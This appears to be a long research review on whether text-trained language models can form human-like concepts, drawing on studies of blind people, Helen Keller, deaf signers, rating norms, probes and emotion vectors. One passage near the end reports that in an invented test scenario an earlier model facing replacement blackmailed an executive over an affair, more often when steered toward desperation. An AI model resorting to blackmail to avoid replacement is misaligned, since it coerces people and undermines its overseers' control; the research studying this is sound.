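People also learn some links between colours and feelings through language. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) point out in *Learning about color from language* that many people born blind associate colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, for instance red with "hot" and blue with "cold". This weakens the argument that such associations must come from seeing things such as glowing embers, although a blind person who hears that embers are red still knows what heat feels like.

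### Two forms of colour knowledge in the brain

Blind and sighted people who give the same answer may still be using different kinds of knowledge. In 2020, Xiaoying Wang and colleagues scanned the brains of both groups as they processed the names of fruits and vegetables, looking for areas where things of similar colour, such as strawberries and tomatoes, produced similar patterns of activity. They found these patterns in a non-visual area near the front of the left temporal lobe in both groups, and in areas involved in seeing colour in the sighted group. They concluded that the brain stores knowledge of colour in at least two forms, one from the senses and one from language and reasoning, and that sighted people have both.

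This result partly supports both sides of the argument over embodied cognition. Barsalou's theory predicts the form that comes from the senses, but the other form also seems to be real knowledge, and blind people use it without any visual experience to replay. The two forms may also work together. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system* (2025) finds that knowledge in the visual areas depends on a link to language.

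Blind people's brains also respond differently to visual words than to abstract ones. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* (Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared responses to words for things blind people can't perceive, such as "rainbow", with responses to words for things they can feel and hear, such as "rain", and to abstract words, such as "justice". The response to words like "rainbow" differed from both of the others. Blind people still understand a rainbow as a thing in the sky, and they have been outdoors and know where the sky is.

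Having only one form of knowledge can affect how people organise a concept. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which blind and sighted people judged how similar common objects were. The two groups' judgements were very close overall (correlation above 0.88), but blind people gave less weight to colour, even when they knew the colours. Somebody can know that bananas and lemons are both yellow without feeling that this makes them alike. A text-only model could have a similar gap, and a quiz about the colours of fruit wouldn't reveal it.

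### Helen Keller before and after language

Unlike Kelli and the other blind participants, Helen Keller spent several years with almost no language, though she had a body and a family. An illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months. In 1887, when Keller was six, Anne Sullivan began teaching her by spelling words into her hand. Keller wrote in *The World I Live In* (1908), "Before my teacher came to me, I did not know that I am." She said that she began to think only when she learned the meaning of "I" and "me".

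If this is accurate, hunger, touch and a loving family weren't enough to give her a concept of herself, and she needed words. That would fit the view that the self is largely a story, and would be harder to reconcile with the view that the concept comes straight from the body.

But Keller was describing her early childhood more than twenty years later, in the language she said she had lacked then. Her earlier book, *The Story of My Life* (1903), contradicts her account. In it, she recalled knowing before Sullivan arrived that she was different from other people, because she had noticed that they talked with their mouths. She also had dozens of gestures of her own by then. To ask for ice cream, she would imitate working the freezer and shiver. A child who notices that she differs from other people already has some idea of herself, though perhaps not one she could think about or put in a story.

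Her memory was unreliable in another way. At 11, she wrote a story that closely resembled a published one. Somebody had read her the published story years before, but she didn't remember it. She later admitted that she couldn't always distinguish her own thoughts from what she had read. Her account of life before language may therefore be partly shaped by the philosophy and religious writing she read as an adult.

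A reviewer of Keller's autobiography complained in 1903 that all her knowledge was hearsay, because she described sights and sounds that she had only read about. People now make the same accusation against language models. Most readers today would find the reviewer's complaint unfair, since Keller understood what she was writing about well enough to argue, campaign and joke about it. But she had smelled gardens and felt the vibrations of music through her hands, so her case doesn't show that hearsay alone would have been enough.

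### Living without touch or a sense of limb position

In 1971, when Ian Waterman was 19, an illness destroyed the nerves that let him feel touch and sense the position of his body below the neck. He could still feel pain and temperature. His muscles still worked, but he couldn't control them. He taught himself to sit, stand and walk again by watching his body and thinking about each movement, so he fell over if the lights went out while he was standing.

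In studies published in 2021, Chris Miall and colleagues tested what Waterman knew about his own body and compared him with a woman known as KS, who was born without these senses. Both tried to recognise the right proportions of their hands in stretched and squashed photographs, pointed to where parts of a hidden hand were, and judged how far they could reach. They gave consistent answers about the shape of their hands and the length of their arms. Waterman was better at judging the shape of his hands than KS or people with ordinary sensation, presumably because he has watched them closely for decades. KS was less accurate than the others at locating parts of her hidden hand.

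Another experiment measured how quickly Waterman and KS noticed lights in different positions. People usually respond differently to things close to their hands. Waterman showed no such effect, but KS did, as long as she could see her hands. Miall and colleagues suggest that KS may have developed a partial substitute based on sight because she grew up without these senses. Waterman, who had relied on them for 19 years, seems to have lost his automatic awareness of his body and to depend on deliberate attention.

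Waterman and KS both know who they are, so a person can have a concept of self without ever having had touch or a sense of limb position. This counts against any theory that treats those senses as essential, though two people are a very small sample. It counts much less against the theories of Damasio and Seth, because Waterman and KS still have living bodies to regulate. They also both act and see the results. If sight can replace touch in linking an intention to a movement, perhaps other feedback could too, such as the error messages a software agent receives. But a text-only model learning from a fixed collection of documents gets no feedback from its own actions.

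### Understanding false beliefs in a new sign language

Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua lived apart from one another and communicated with their families by simple gestures. Then new schools in Managua brought deaf children together, and the children created a sign language. Those who arrived in the 1980s learned it from the older ones and made it richer. The older signers therefore grew up with a less developed language than the younger ones, and had few signs for thinking, knowing or believing.

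Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that this affected how the signers understood other people. The researchers showed fewer than 20 signers picture stories that took very little language to follow and had the endings missing. In a story of this type, a boy puts a toy away and leaves, his brother moves it, and the boy comes back for it. To pick the right ending, the signer has to realise that the boy will look where he left it. The older signers, who were adults, mostly failed, while the younger ones, mostly teenagers, did much better. About two years later, some of the older signers had learned more signs for mental states and had also improved at the stories.

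The older signers had bodies, friends and decades of experience of other people, so their limited language seems to have held them back. A language model, by contrast, has plenty of language about who knew what and who had been misled, but no experience of misleading anyone. The study suggests that such language does more than label what social life has already taught.

Between the two tests, the older signers had also begun spending more time with younger ones, so vocabulary may not account for all of the change in their results. Some experiments also suggest that babies who can't yet talk expect a person with a false belief to look in the wrong place, although other researchers have had trouble replicating these findings. If the findings hold up, language may help people use an understanding they already have, rather than create it. A system with language but without that earlier understanding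 might then learn something different from the same sentences.

The ability to track what other people know matters for the concept of community because much of village life depends on who has heard what. A man who thinks his neighbour still owes him money will behave differently from one who knows that she left it with his wife. The Nicaraguan study is good evidence that language helps people follow such situations, but it can't show that language alone would be enough for someone who had never lived in a community.

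### Children and fishermen who know nature differently

Everyone lives in an ecosystem, but people differ greatly in how much they see of other species. In the 1980s the psychologist Susan Carey reported that young American children reason about animals by comparing them with people. If the children hear that people have an unfamiliar substance inside them, they expect dogs to have it too, but they are less willing to conclude that people have it after hearing that dogs do.

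Norbert Ross, Douglas Medin, John Coley and Scott Atran suspected that the human-centred pattern was particular to city children. In a study published in 2003, they gave a similar task to urban children, rural children from the majority culture, and children of the Menominee, a Native American nation in Wisconsin. Only the urban children showed the pattern. Even the youngest rural children reasoned from how closely related the living things were. Menominee children of all ages and older rural children also reasoned from ecological relations. For example, a child might expect a substance found in bees to turn up in bears, because bears eat honey.

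So children who had less contact with nature reasoned about it differently. Later studies suggest that the urban children had learned to put people at the centre of their reasoning, so the result may be less discouraging than it seems for a system with no contact at all. Patricia Herrmann, Sandra Waxman and Medin found in 2010 that urban five-year-olds put people at the centre but three-year-olds don't. Waxman and colleagues then read urban five-year-olds either a factual book about bears or a story about bears who live like a human family. The children who heard the factual book reasoned more biologically afterwards.

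This matters for text-trained systems because their training data includes both factual books, such as field guides, and stories about talking animals. Contact with nature is one way to acquire ecological habits of thought, but a factual book can also change how a child reasons, at least for a short time. A model's habits may likewise depend on the proportion of each kind of book in its training data, and on which kind a question resembles.

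Sight may encourage people to think less ecologically about living things. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) found that blind and sighted people judge the similarity of birds differently. It notes that sighted adults in industrialised societies tend to compare living things by appearance, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. A learner without sight would at least not be distracted by plumage, but it is still unknown whether blind bird experts think more like sighted experts.

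People with similar experience can form different concepts. In 2006 Medin and colleagues compared Menominee and majority-culture expert fishermen in Wisconsin. Both groups fished in the same area, in much the same ways, and knew the same species. When asked to sort the fish into groups, the majority-culture experts tended to go by biological family or by which fish were worth catching, while the Menominee experts more often grouped fish that share a habitat.

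The researchers also asked, at a fast pace, how various pairs of fish affect each other. The Menominee experts reported more relations, including more where the two species help each other. Majority-culture experts tended to think of adult fish, and so of big fish eating smaller ones, while the Menominee experts considered the whole life cycle, including the egg stage, when even a large predator can be eaten by other fish. When the researchers asked about fewer pairs and allowed more time, the difference largely disappeared. The majority-culture experts knew about the other relations but didn't think of them as readily.

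A language model could likewise answer every direct question about pike and perch correctly, yet describe pike mainly as something to catch when asked an open question about a lake.

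## Comparing the word concepts of models and people

Psychologists study concepts with both direct and open questions. For a direct question, people rate a word on a given scale, such as how much they experience a pike by smelling it, from 0 to 5. In an open task called property generation, people list whatever a word brings to mind, and researchers sort the answers into kinds. Language models can do both tasks, so researchers can compare their answers with people's to test whether they organise concepts as people do.

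The two methods can give different results because a rating scale supplies part of the answer. Someone rating how strongly "funeral" relates to emotion only has to judge the connection, while someone listing what the word brings to mind has to come up with grief unprompted, and may think of black coats first. Some of the expert fishermen in Wisconsin likewise knew about relations between fish that they didn't mention until they had more time. Lists also have a drawback, since somebody has to decide whether "hug" counts as a movement, a feeling or a relationship.

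### Ratings of feelings, senses and actions

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses two collections of ratings by English speakers. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine each one is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word stands for through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five body parts, such as the hands or torso. About 4,442 words appear in both collections.

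The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the human participants. When they asked how much the model experienced a word through the senses or movement, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience the word. The participants were therefore describing themselves, while the models were making predictions about people, which someone can do from reading alone.

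On most of the general scales, the models' ratings had correlations above 0.5 with people's, and GPT-4's reached 0.93 for pleasantness. The correlations were weaker for the senses and for actions. Because people also disagree with one another, the researchers checked whether each model's ratings were as close to individual people's ratings as those were to one another. GPT-4's were on all seven general scales, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. The other three models' were on some of the general scales but on none of the senses or body parts. A model's ratings can even be closer to individuals' ratings than those are to one another, because a rating near the average tends to be closer to any one person's rating than another person's unusual rating is.

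### Comparing whole patterns of ratings

Comparing ratings on one scale at a time can be misleading. As Xu and colleagues point out, people may rate pasta and roses equally high for smell, but they still consider pasta more like noodles than roses because of how it looks and tastes. Representational similarity analysis therefore uses all the scales together. It treats each word's ratings as a position in space, measures the distance between every pair of words, and checks whether the pairs, ranked by distance, fall in the same order for a model and a person. The example below uses invented ratings for smell, taste and sight.

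| | A person's ratings | A model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 4, 5, 4 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Noodles | 3, 5, 4 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Roses | 4, 0, 5 | 5, 1, 4 |

For the person, the distances are:

pasta to noodles: √(1² + 0² + 0²) = 1

pasta to roses: √(0² + 5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1

noodles to roses: √(1² + 5² + 1²) ≈ 5.2

For the model, the same three distances are 1, 4.4 and 3.7. Pasta and noodles are the closest pair for both people and the model, but the furthest pair differs. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.5. In the actual study, each comparison covered at least 50 words, which make at least 1,225 pairs.

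The researchers reported the differences between kinds of scale as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. The GPT models matched people only slightly less well on the sensory scales than on the general ones (*d* = −0.13), but much less well on the action scales (*d* = −1.87). The Google models matched people much less well on both the sensory and action scales than on the general ones (*d* = −2.46 and −2.24). The title's claim that models fail to recover sensorimotor features therefore fits the Google models better than the GPT models, whose sensory ratings were almost as human-like as their general ones.

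These figures compare different kinds of scale, and people may agree less in their torso ratings than in their pleasantness ratings, which would lower the match for any rater. When the researchers allowed for disagreement among people, GPT-4's shortfall on the action scales was modest. It was largest for the torso, at 0.36 of the typical spread, and GPT-4 did better than the human benchmark on the hand and arm scale.

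A good match could also arise because models and people both separate words for things from words for ideas. If so, their similarity judgements could correlate even if they agreed on little else. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tests this and concludes that concreteness critically drives the match. Xu and colleagues removed the effect of concreteness from their own ratings and found nearly the same pattern across the scales. The results are compatible, because concreteness could account for much of a model's overall match even if the model is better at rating pleasantness than movement.

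### Newer models on the same kind of task

Those four models date from 2023. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to colour, emotion or morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's.

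To interpret this number, the researchers estimated how well the average ratings of two separate groups of people would correlate, which is the highest correlation a model could reasonably reach. The study reports this ceiling as 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in the appendix. If the lower figure is right, the best models rate these words about as well as anyone could expect.

Many models still did poorly on actions. On the one scale about how a word relates to one's own movement, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.39, but Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller Google model, scored 0.69. None of these models has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why their scores differ so much.

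A good score also does not show that a model has anything like the experience being rated. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, point out that even people can sometimes produce such ratings from verbal cues. Researchers can also train a model on the ratings themselves, as in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026).

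### Whether training on images helps

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues used this difference to test whether images help. They reasoned that any benefit should be greatest on scales closely related to sight. In people's ratings, ease of imagining is closely related to sight (a correlation of 0.69) and taste is not (0.01). GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 followed this pattern, with closeness to sight accounting for about 70% of their variation. It accounted for 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

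The pattern is suggestive, but the models in each pair differ in more than vision, and two results suggest that a better text-only model can improve on the same scales. DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text without images, did about as well as GPT-4 when Xu and colleagues tested it. In the newer study, Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 rose from −0.16 on the sensory scales with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to 0.73 with 70 billion.

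Comparisons between closely related models are fairer, but their results are mixed. Alibaba's text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on the sensory scales, while the version that also takes images scored 0.30. Lee and colleagues had models rate 3,611 of the Lancaster words and found that GPT-4o, which also handles sound and video, did no better than GPT-4.

*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) gives evidence that images help. It compared Llama text models with the vision models that Meta built from them, using text-only questions. The larger vision model's ratings of how concrete words are came closer to people's. The vision models also answered more questions correctly (77.5% against 68.0% in the smaller pair) and gained most on questions about concrete things. However, Meta said when it released the vision models that it had added vision without changing the text model's parameters,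 so it is hard to see how the pictures could have improved answers to text-only questions so much.

Training on images may also change how a model uses its knowledge without adding to it. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, reach this conclusion about knowledge of which things are kinds of others. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) used a task that is much easier with a picture than with a written description. Standard training on images taught models to use a picture they were given but not to picture what they read, so they didn't get meaningfully better at the written version. A different training method did help, so the failure isn't inevitable.

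### What models list for abstract words

Chlapanis and colleagues also gave their 21 models two property-generation tasks. For the first, they used 293 abstract nouns from a German study, translated into English, and asked for four properties of each. The instructions gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example properties of "sympathy". These illustrate the four kinds of answer the researchers counted: sensorimotor features, social situations, inner states and verbal associations.

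The leading models gave far more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer inner states. Their totals for sensorimotor features and social situations were closer to people's. But a model can match people's totals while giving those kinds of answers for different words. For example, if people mention feelings for "guilt" and friends for "loyalty", a model that does the reverse will have the same totals. So for each kind of answer, the researchers correlated people's and models' percentages across all the words, then averaged the four correlations.

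The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of about 0.97. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. The models resembled one another more than they resembled people, even though different companies made them.

The second task was a guessing game with 236 abstract words, in which each answer consisted of five clues to help a partner guess the word. The best result was 0.33 according to the main text and 0.36 according to the full table, against a ceiling of 0.91. Participants in this study answered in English, so the translation from German can't be the main reason for the low scores.

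A Gemini model did the sorting, and on the first task its labels matched a human expert's 67% of the time. Two human coders in the original study had agreed 77% of the time. However, when the researchers used human labels for three of the models instead, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01.

The ceiling of 0.97 is a more serious problem for interpreting the gap. It measures how well one group of people matches another, and averaging over a group removes individual quirks. Ten sets of answers from one model are more like ten sets from one person. A single person would probably also fall well short of 0.97, so the gap between a model and a typical individual is likely to be smaller than the gap between 0.37 and 0.97.

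### Looking for the missing feelings inside a model

The models' good ratings suggest that they can connect words with emotions when asked, even though they rarely list emotions unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for these connections inside two Gemma models, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content.

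To find candidates, they wrote sentences that made the final noun easy to guess, then removed it. One described a birthday party that friends had kept secret, and the missing word was "surprise". They recorded which features were active just before the model would have supplied the noun, and kept those that responded to several nouns of the same kind. Then they checked how well each feature's activity matched people's ratings of the 751 nouns. For most scales, the best feature had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8. One feature responded to emotional states, another to food and taste, and another to family relations.

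The researchers also kept features highly active while the smaller model did the first property-generation task. Raising a feature for inner states increased answers about inner states by 9.4%, and raising a social feature increased social answers by 14.7%. So these features can affect what the model lists. But because the intervention forces them to be active, it doesn't show how much the model normally uses them. The researchers also say the intervention doesn't close the gap between the model and people.

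### Whether a missing body explains the gap

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that language models don't ground abstract concepts as people do, and that larger models or better training on text probably won't change this. The first conclusion fairly describes the answers if "ground" refers to the kinds of properties that come to mind. It is much less clear that the lack of a body causes the difference.

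On the guessing game, models did better on concrete words, where the best model reached 0.53, than on abstract ones. One would expect the opposite if models did badly because they can't see or touch anything. A defender of grounded cognition could reply that abstract words depend more on inner feelings, which the models' lists lacked. That would fit the results, but then the important thing models lack is feelings, which cameras and robot arms wouldn't supply.

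The two best models on the first task work only with text, although GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can all take images. One of the two, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.37, while the Qwen model of the same size that takes images scored 0.27. These results count against the idea that images are enough, but they don't show what a body with needs of its own would add.

Developers had trained all 21 models as assistants, which could also shape their answers. This training rewards clear and informative replies and often discourages models from claiming feelings, so it could easily lead a model to answer "guilt" with "responsibility" rather than "a sinking stomach". The researchers attribute the excess of verbal associations to learning to predict text, but they didn't test any models trained only to predict text, so they can't distinguish the two causes.

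Size didn't help either. The largest Gemma model in the first task scored 0.20, below the 0.29 of a version less than half its size. The researchers take this as a sign that more training on text won't close the gap. But larger models were much better at rating words, so they had evidently learned more about how words relate to the senses, even though their lists were no more human-like. The gap therefore seems to reflect what models tend to say rather than a shortage of information in text, and new instructions or training might change that tendency.

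### Human-like structure from prediction alone

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They used models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, mainly Meta's Llama 3 70B.

Researchers gave a language model descriptions of things, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. After 24 worked examples, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. To test whether it was copying, they included the description they were asking about among the examples, with a wrong label such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples about other things, the model increasingly gave the right word, which suggests that it was using relations among concepts and not only matching the description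 to an earlier example.

The researchers then took the model's internal vector for each description and compared the arrangement of these vectors with people's ratings of things on scales suited to their category, such as speed for animals or age for clothing. Predictions based on the vectors had correlations above 0.5 with these ratings for 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale, with a median of 0.82. The vectors also helped to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the same things.

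The match was weaker on a task in which people saw pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and because people differ in their choices, the best possible prediction would be right about 68% of the time. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. People born blind also have trouble with the colours of animals, so a lack of sight may matter most for these properties.

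This study and *The Grounding Gap* tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Xu, Zhang and colleagues worked mostly with concrete objects and left abstract concepts for later research. They also measured a model's internal state after it had read a careful description, whereas Chlapanis and colleagues counted what models wrote when given a single word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model doesn't necessarily use these internal representations when it writes ordinary text. So a model could have learned much of how people arrange concepts and still write lists of properties unlike people's. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the property-generation tasks before and after its training as an assistant.

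Their results are good evidence that a model can learn from text alone much of how people organise concepts of everyday objects. They don't show that the model's words refer to those objects, or that the model has experienced any of them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues say their findings support Piantadosi and Hill's view of meaning, though the evidence is again about similarity more than inference.

### Words close to self, community and ecosystem

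None of these studies reports separate results for "self", "community" or "ecosystem", so the nearest evidence comes from results for particular types of answer and rating scale. This evidence is somewhat better for "community". On the first property-generation task, most models matched people more closely on which words evoke social situations than on which words evoke inner states. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had correlations of 0.38 for social situations and 0.16 for inner states. On the rating task, even small models did fairly well on the social scale.

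The shortage of inner states matters more for "self". Damasio and Seth place bodily feeling at the centre of the self, and many people would probably mention feelings if asked what the word brings to mind. A model that rarely lists inner states might describe a self mainly in terms of identity, consciousness and personality. It could still answer correctly if asked whether hunger is part of being a self.

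The concept of an ecosystem includes both things people can sense and relations they can't. The best recent models rate sensory qualities well, so they may have learned that a marsh smells and a frog croaks. Neither method tests whether models have learned the relations, such as how the loss of wolves affects saplings.

The human ratings also come from particular groups. The Glasgow raters came from one university's community and had an average age of about 22, and the Lancaster raters were experienced users of an online work platform. A model that matched their ratings perfectly would have learned how those English speakers rate "forest" or "neighbour", but a Cree hunter or a Menominee fisherman might rate these words differently.

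## Looking inside models and adding what text does not supply

What a model writes depends on the wording of the question and on the model's training as an assistant, so researchers also examine the activity inside the network. Another approach is to give a model data that ordinary text lacks, such as people's ratings, pictures or a robot's sensor readings, and test what improves.

### How a probe works and what it can miss

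A probe is a simple classifier or regression that tries to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents how dangerous animals are. She collects people's danger ratings for 200 animals, has the model read each animal's name, and records the numbers that one layer of the network produces. A real layer produces thousands of numbers, but imagine that it produces only two: 3 and 1 for "wolf", and 1 and 2 for "deer". The probe looks for weights that turn these numbers into the ratings. Weights of 2 and −1, for example, give:

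wolf: (2 × 3) − (1 × 1) = 5

deer: (2 × 1) − (1 × 2) = 0

She fits the weights using 150 of the animals and tests them on the other 50. If the weights predict those ratings too, the activity contains information about danger.

The network may not use this information, however. Pollen in the mud of a lake lets a botanist work out which trees once grew nearby, but the lake does nothing with the pollen. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change its activity and see whether its output changes, which they call steering. In this example, the researcher could add the "danger" pattern while the model reads about a deer, and see whether the model advises people to keep away.

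A probe can also succeed by learning quirks of its training examples. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a lasting record of a speaker's mood. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions in invented dialogues, where guessing would be right 7% of the time. The probe was right between 71% and 83% of the time in four of the five kinds of dialogue, including one in which the speaker hid the emotion. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that produced the strongest responses had little emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the dialogues.

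### Colours and directions learned from text

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the arrangement of colour words inside text-only models with CIELAB, a map of colours in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements matched better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. So text teaches a model something about which colours look alike, though this comparison can't show whether the model uses that information.

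In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) asked models to apply such an arrangement to a new situation. They wrote small grids of zeros containing a single 1 as text and labelled some of them, so that a grid with the 1 on one side had the answer "left". Then they showed the model a grid with the 1 on the other side. The labelled examples didn't include the word "right", so the model had to know from its training that right is the opposite of left, and work out what that meant in the grid. They did the same with compass directions, and with colours written as three numbers for red, green and blue.

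Web pages contain many number grids and colour codes, so a model might have memorised the answers. To check, Patel and Pavlick also swapped "left" with "right", rotated the compass directions by a quarter turn, and rotated the whole set of colours. These changes preserve the relations between the labels. If east is relabelled "north", for example, west is relabelled "south". A model that relies on such relations should do equally well with the changed labels, while a model that relies on memory should do worse. Neither method helps when the labels are random.

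This is how often GPT-3 gave the right word when that word wasn't among its examples:

| | True labels | Swapped or rotated labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 was therefore using relations among the words. Much smaller models from the GPT-2 family did about as well on directions as choosing a direction word at random. Some of GPT-3's mistakes were sensible, such as "maroon" for dark red.

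This fits Søgaard's argument that a text-only model would need very little contact with the world to connect its words to things. But GPT-3 was wrong most of the time, even when "red" counted as a correct answer for "deep tuscan red". The grids were also text, so the experiment shows that a model can match one arrangement of symbols to another from a few examples, which is different from physically turning right.

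### What a model learns about fear without a heartbeat

Emotions are a harder case than colours because they involve the body. A frightened person's heart races and their muscles tense. Damasio and Seth think such feelings are the basis of the self. Sofroniew and colleagues studied what a model learns about emotions.

Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. The stories could not name the emotion and had to convey it through things like behaviour, tone of voice and physical sensations. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text, which left one vector for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "calm".

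The main differences among the vectors matched those that psychologists find when people rate emotions. One separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones (a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings), and another separated intense emotions from mild ones (0.66). The researchers weren't surprised, and expected that much simpler word vectors might show the same pattern.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says that they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers of the network, even though the user sounded equally cheerful in both versions. To respond like this, the model must connect the number with what such a dose does to a body.

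Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the vectors. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities, such as putting data into tables or helping somebody to defraud elderly people, and scored each activity with the kind of system used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, vectors that better predicted the model's original choices also tended to change those choices more when added (a correlation of 0.85). This match is better evidence that the model uses the vectors than steering alone, which could show only that the model reacts to an artificial change in its internal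 activity.

The effects extended beyond stated preferences to behavior. In an invented office scenario, an earlier version of the model learned that a new system would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering towards desperation raised the rate to 72%.

Sonnet 4.5 can process images, so it may not have learned about emotions from text alone. But the researchers found broadly similar patterns before and after its training as an assistant, which suggests that it learned most of this by predicting what people and characters would do next. That is good evidence that a system without a body can learn how fear relates to danger and behaviour, and can organise emotions somewhat as people do. It isn't evidence that the system feels afraid, and the researchers don't claim it is.

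The researchers also found that, in conversations, the model used one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other person's, whether the speaker was the user or the assistant. The same division appeared when they renamed the pair "Person 1" and "Person 2". This bears on the concept of self because it resembles knowing that "I" means whoever is speaking. But whereas a person experiences only their own fear from the inside, the researchers found no vectors reserved for the assistant's own emotions, though they may have missed some.

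The vectors mostly followed whichever emotion mattered for the next few words, rather than lasting as a mood does. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad even while reading a cheerful sentence. The model can access earlier parts of the conversation, so it may not need to carry a mood forward.

### Whether these are emotions or only ideas of them

Sofroniew and colleagues describe what they found as "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of emotional people and driven by internal representations of emotions. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think this claims too much. They argue that emotions both help a person interpret a situation and reorganise the person's thinking. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and affects what people remember.

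Goldenberg and Gross give the model partial credit on interpretation. But they think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the meaning of a word than like an emotion, because brain scans haven't found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. This objection is hard to assess, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector for fear however much the stories differ.

Their argument about reorganisation is more persuasive. The network performs the same sequence of calculations whether or not the "afraid" vector is active, and they see no sign that the network speeds up or that its attention narrows for a whole episode. In their view, the vector affects the next word in the same way as anything else in the conversation. The blackmail results show a large change in the model's decisions, but that change could come from either an idea of desperation or desperation itself.

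Goldenberg and Gross think an emotion can occur without a racing heart or even a conscious feeling. They point out that a group can be afraid, with its members' attention fixed on a threat and its decisions speeding up, even though it has no single body. A language model could have emotions in this sense if its internal states kept reorganising its processing over time. But every member of a frightened crowd has a body, so the example shows only that an emotion can be spread over many bodies, not that it can exist without any.

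### Differences that leave no trace in text

Representing fear helps a model predict text, because frightened people act differently and writers describe what they do. Other differences may never affect what anyone writes. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) works out which differences a model has to represent to predict text as well as possible.

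Suppose half of all marshes have frogs and half have lost them. In descriptions of a marsh at night, a certain word is "loud" 90% of the time if there are frogs and 10% of the time if there aren't, and otherwise "quiet". A model that distinguishes the two kinds of marsh and uses the right probabilities for each has an average penalty of 0.47 bits on that word. If a model treats all marshes alike, its best option is to give both words a probability of 0.5, which makes the penalty 1 bit.

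cost of ignoring the frogs: 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

If such a description comes up once in every 1,000 predictions, ignoring the frogs raises the average loss by only about 0.0005 bits per prediction. Dalla Riva shows that when there is also pressure to keep a model simple, small distinctions like this one are lost first. If the two kinds of marsh made no difference to any text, ignoring the frogs would not raise the loss at all. Nothing in training would then push the model to distinguish the marshes, though an animal that could hear the frogs might still have reason to.

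The theory makes the worry about what text leaves out more precise, but it describes an ideal predictor. Dalla Riva checked the theory on very small networks trained on translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where the networks had to learn to distinguish the languages. The theory doesn't establish how many of the differences that matter to a frog or a villager are missing from text. It does predict that further training can restore a distinction that text supports only weakly, if the new training rewards it.

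### Training a model on people's ratings

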